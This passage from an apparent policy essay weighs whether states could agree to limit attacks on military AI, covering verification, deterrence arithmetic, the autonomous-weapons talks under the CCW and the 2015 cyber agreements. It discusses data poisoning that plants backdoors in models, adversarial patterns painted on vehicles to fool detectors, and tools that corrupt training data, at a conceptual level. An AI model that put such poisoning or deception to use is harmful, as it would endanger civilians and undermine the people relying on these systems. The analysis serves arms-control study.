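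States can bargain away missiles more easily than their knowledge of flaws in an enemy's detectors. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors watched the other. A state can't give up its knowledge of a flaw in this way, because revealing the flaw lets the enemy repair it. Two states could reveal one flaw each, but both would pick one they valued little, and neither would know what the other had kept.

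A ban on the tools would fail too, because states need them to find and repair weaknesses in their own models. An agreement would therefore have to ban certain uses, and its members would need a way to find out who was breaking it.

### The verification problem

Suppose state B wants to accuse state A of poisoning its targeting model. To convince other countries, B would have to show them the model or the training data, which they could then use to attack the model themselves. If B showed them only the suspicious images, A could say that B had forged them. B might reasonably decide to retrain the model and keep the weakness secret instead.

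Searching A's files instead would mean letting foreign inspectors into an intelligence service. They would also be looking for very little data, which satellites could not detect. The 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues contain roughly two megabytes of text.

A state could allow some inspection without handing over its model. It could run the model in a sealed room on 1,000 test images chosen by a neutral body, and release only the number it got right. That number carries about 10 bits of information, so inspectors would learn almost nothing about the weights but could still check whether a weapon met an agreed standard of reliability. The state might, however, submit a better model than the one it uses. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, could reveal this, provided that someone checked it on the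 actual weapons. Each update would need a new test and hash.

None of this would reveal who had attacked whom, and that matters for deterrence. A state that gains G by breaking an agreement will be deterred only if

d × a × F > G

where d is the chance that the victim discovers the attack, a is the chance that it can then identify the attacker convincingly, and F is the cost of the response to the attacker. Take a gain of 3. If victims discover a fifth of poisoning attacks and can prove who was responsible for half of those, F must exceed 30, ten times what the attacker gained. If d and a are both 90 percent, as they might be for patterns that an army paints openly on vehicles, F only has to exceed about 3.7. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agreement on visible acts needs much milder penalties than one on hidden acts.

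States can observe each other's use of decoys and camouflage, but they have little reason to ban them. Armies have used them for centuries, the law of war permits them, and they save the lives of the soldiers who use them. A ban would mainly help whichever side had the better sensors. It would also require judges to decide whether an army had chosen a camouflage pattern to fool software or people, and many patterns do both.

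The SALT I agreements of 1972 are an important precedent for limiting concealment. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other sensors that each used to check the other's compliance, and not to deliberately hide things to impede those checks. Both wanted the missile counts to be believable, and they remained free to hide tanks and troops. States might accept a similar rule for AI that monitors a treaty, but it would not cover AI that finds targets.

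### Fragility in the debate over autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The ease of fooling AI bears on that debate in two opposite ways.

Vulnerability to adversarial attacks is a reason to restrict autonomous weapons, because an army can't predict a weapon's effects if the enemy can choose what the weapon sees. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a clause in the July 2026 draft that would prohibit using an autonomous weapon when its effects can't be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The draft would also require the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The paper doesn't discuss adversarial attacks, but its reasoning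 applies well to them, because a detector that passes every ordinary test is still unpredictable in a city at war if it fails when someone paints a bus.

The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon restricted to tanks would avoid hitting the bus in that case. But it would still rely on its detector to identify tanks, so a pattern that makes a bus look like a tank to the detector would defeat the restriction.

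Paint, decoys and smoke may lessen soldiers' need for a treaty, since soldiers can adapt quickly and have the means to do so. These measures are much less useful to civilians, who rarely know which detector is overhead or what would fool it, and who can't retaliate when it makes a mistake. Successful countermeasures may even put civilians in more danger, if the weapon's owner responds by loosening the detector until it matches civilian trucks too.

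The argument for countermeasures also undermines the case for autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Russia opposes new restrictions partly because it thinks these weapons can reduce harm to civilians (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The weapons can do so only if they identify targets correctly, which is less likely if an enemy can easily fool them.

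The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, said that states should not make or stockpile autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. As a compromise of sorts, it let them keep a minimum number for training and for "the development of countermeasures". The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions has a similar exception. The draft's exception would have allowed a state to keep a forbidden AI weapon to learn how to fool it.

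That clause has probably been removed. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the group's last session, the chair announced that he had removed a paragraph after many failed attempts to word it. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which it said covered manufacturing "and other issues". That description fits the clause that contains the exception for countermeasures.

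Several other provisions of the December draft would limit the damage from an attack, although they may have been written with ordinary malfunctions in mind. Under the draft, states should restrict how long an autonomous weapon operates, where, and how many targets it can engage by itself, which would reduce the harm a deceived weapon could do. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission significantly through "real-time machine learning" without a person's involvement, which would make it harder for an enemy to poison a weapon that learns in the field. The draft calls for realistic tests, but not for tests in which someone tries to fool the weapon. Its provision on preventing bias in data covers only "unintended bias", not bias that an enemy introduces deliberately by poisoning the data.

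Rules like these could reduce attacks on military AI even without mentioning them. If states had to show that a weapon was predictable before using it, they would have more reason to harden its models, and attackers would gain less from trying to deceive those models.

### Five possible limits

No states have tried the following limits for military AI, so the ratings are judgements based on how similar agreements have worked.

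| Limit | Shared interest | Can states check it? | Likely enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare nuclear command and warning systems | Strong | Partly, through the owner's monitoring | Fear of nuclear war |
| Don't make systems target protected people | Fairly strong | Yes for painted patterns, rarely for poisoned data | Trials and public blame |
| Don't poison public data | Broad but uneven | The poison sometimes, the culprit rarely | Weak |
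| Allow espionage but not sabotage | Moderate | Only the owner can, and only in part | Retaliation |
| Report dangerous incidents | Strong in a crisis | Little to check | Reciprocity |

**Nuclear systems.** The case for sparing nuclear command and warning systems is the strongest, because an attacker that causes a false alarm may be the country the victim strikes in response. The United States and the Soviet Union set a useful precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could ban corrupting the data, models or sensors that warn of a nuclear attack, or the networks that carry nuclear orders. It should still allow decoys that hide missile launchers, since they make a first strike harder.

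The difficulty is deciding which systems an agreement would protect. American early-warning satellites can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so an enemy in a conventional war would have a strong reason to deceive the software that interprets their data. A state could also call ordinary systems nuclear to protect them, or refuse to name its real nuclear systems for fear of giving the enemy a list of targets. A workable agreement might cover only a few systems that both sides already know about. It would also have to ban intrusion for spying, because a system's owner couldn't tell whether an intruder meant to spy on it or sabotage it.

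Governments have so far concentrated on their own use of AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded continued human control over nuclear command and communications systems, including those with AI, according to the United Nations. Such control might keep a program from launching a missile after someone deceives it, but wouldn't prevent the deception itself.

**Protected people.** In many cases, the law already forbids causing attacks on protected people. A new agreement would be useful where lawyers disagree, for instance about whether an army may put patterns on buses in its own country so that the enemy wastes missiles on them. States could promise not to make civilians, medical staff or their vehicles look like targets to military software, whatever the purpose and whoever the civilians are.

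Painted patterns would be fairly easy to investigate. Anyone can photograph a bus, and investigators could run the photo through several publicly available detectors without anyone handing over a military model. If an odd pattern made most of the detectors classify the bus as a tank, it would probably not be a coincidence. A negative result would prove less, because the pattern might work only on the model it was designed for. Poisoned data would be much harder to trace. Most governments would probably accept this limit, but it would do little to restrain a force that wants the enemy to be blamed for killing civilians.

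Almost every developer, including those who build models for armies, trains on public text and images, so poisoning this data could harm the poisoner's own country. The data is also open to inspection, so independent researchers could keep dated copies of important data sets and look for suspicious changes. But they could usually trace a change only to an anonymous account.

A ban would also need awkward exceptions. Artists can use Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool, to alter their pictures so that they corrupt any model trained on them without permission. AI companies may alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, as US security agencies have advised. A government could disguise its own poisoning as either practice. The ban would be clearer if it covered only a few shared resources that states named in advance, such as maps, medical data and the records that aid agencies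 use.

States will not stop copying one another's AI models, but they could agree not to alter them. Such a rule would preserve an existing distinction, since states already tolerate spying more than sabotage. Its weakness is that the same intrusion can serve both purposes. In 2023 and 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered American power, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for disruption in a crisis. China denied it. The hackers had done little visible damage, so a ban on sabotage alone would not clearly have covered their intrusions.

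The owner of a model can check compliance with part of such an agreement without inspectors. If the owner stores a hash of every training image and every set of weights on a separate computer, it can compare these with fresh hashes after an intrusion to see whether anything has changed. Matching hashes could reassure a government that would otherwise fear tampering. They would not show whether the intruder had copied the model to design camouflage against it, or whether the images were already poisoned when the owner first hashed them.

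**Incident reports.** Reporting is the least demanding of the five. A state that suspected tampering could tell its rival that an alert or a strike might have resulted from a fault, without saying which model was involved or how it had failed. Such a message might have helped if US forces had boarded the Chinese ship in the false AI-assisted report. However, a state will hesitate to admit that its software is compromised, and its rival may suspect that the report is an excuse for a deliberate attack. The rival may also not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

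### Two cyber agreements from 2015

Cyber operations are the closest precedent, since they too are secret, hard to attribute and useful for both espionage and sabotage. States made two well-known attempts to limit them in 2015.

The first was a set of 11 voluntary norms that experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on at the United Nations. Under one norm, states should not knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations. Others protect computer emergency teams and encourage states to report software flaws responsibly.

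The General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with taking part in that attack and in the 2017 NotPetya attack, in which malware spread from Ukraine and caused roughly $10 billion in damage worldwide. Russia has denied responsibility.

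In these cases, the norms did not restrain a state in an armed conflict with its neighbour. They may still have prevented other attacks, but nobody can count those that governments considered and rejected. The norms also gave other states an agreed standard to cite when they blamed Russia. Talks have continued, and Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes how a UN working group adopted its final report in July 2025 and prepared the way for a permanent forum.

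The second agreement was much narrower. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so stealing a military targeting model would not have broken it.

The agreement's apparent early success may have had other causes. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in successful intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. The United States had also charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions shortly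 before Xi's visit in 2015. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

The improvement did not last. By late 2018, US officials were accusing China of violating the agreement, and in December prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from companies in many countries. China rejected the accusations. By then, relations had deteriorated during a trade war, so the threat of new penalties and the reward for restraint both mattered less to Beijing.

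The comparison favours narrow promises between two states that can reward and punish each other. But a promise to limit attacks on military AI would be harder to verify. Private companies like FireEye could watch thousands of business networks and publish what they saw, which gave outsiders some evidence of compliance. Nobody independent watches the servers on which defence ministries train their targeting models. Only the victim would know whether attacks had declined, and it would have reasons to keep that secret.

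### Where the talks stand

The most advanced talks concern autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus. According to the chair's summary in the preparatory meeting's transcript, the report describes what an autonomous weapon is, sets out prohibitions, and covers human judgement and control, risk reduction and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report doesn't reflect all the progress the group had made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But Türkiye's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

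The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether they would be legally binding.

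*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but he and Farge report the same main result. The CCW works by consensus among 128 states, so Russia or the United States can also block whatever the next round of talks produces.

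Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the states that oppose it. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) point to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the UN. Such a treaty might eventually make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would be a poor way to limit attacks on military AI because the countries best able to carry them out probably wouldn't join.

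The CCW talks also leave out much of the AI that armies might attack. The December draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Maven recommends targets to people, so a rule on autonomous weapons would not normally cover it.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the wider subject of military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. The United States also voted against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting the one in 2024. Bruun and colleagues attribute this change partly to the new US administration and to greater international tension. The military AI resolution led to the first UN meeting on the subject, an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting. Such exchanges can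 help governments understand one another's concerns, but they are not binding.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands in 2023, have lost support. The third, in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessments, robust testing and openness about how armies make decisions with AI. Fewer than half of the countries present signed it. The United States, which had supported earlier REAIM commitments, declined, as did China, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared that a less careful enemy would exploit them. Governments that will not sign a voluntary commitment to test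 their own AI are unlikely to agree to stop secretly attacking their adversaries' systems.

The United States and China have made slightly more progress with each other. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two sides could use the channel to report suspected tampering, if both staff it and respond. In November, Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included it. An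 unwritten agreement is hard to verify, and each government can later describe it differently.

These talks barely cover attacks on AI. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons has no clause about poisoning, deceiving or stealing an enemy's AI, and its exception for countermeasures rests on the assumption that states would look for ways to defeat such weapons. The chair's summary of the September report doesn't mention such attacks either. In 2025, states gave the UN secretary-general 11 priorities for future dialogue on military AI. Bruun and colleagues' list of these priorities doesn't include attacks on AI as such, but governments could raise the subject under two that it does include, data governance and confidence-building measures.

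The closest existing language is in the UN cyber norms of 2015, which do not mention AI. Under one of these norms, states should protect the supply chain for digital products and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". A backdoor in a model fits that description well. Governments could declare that the norm covers AI models and training data without negotiating a new text, although the declaration, like the norm, would be voluntary.
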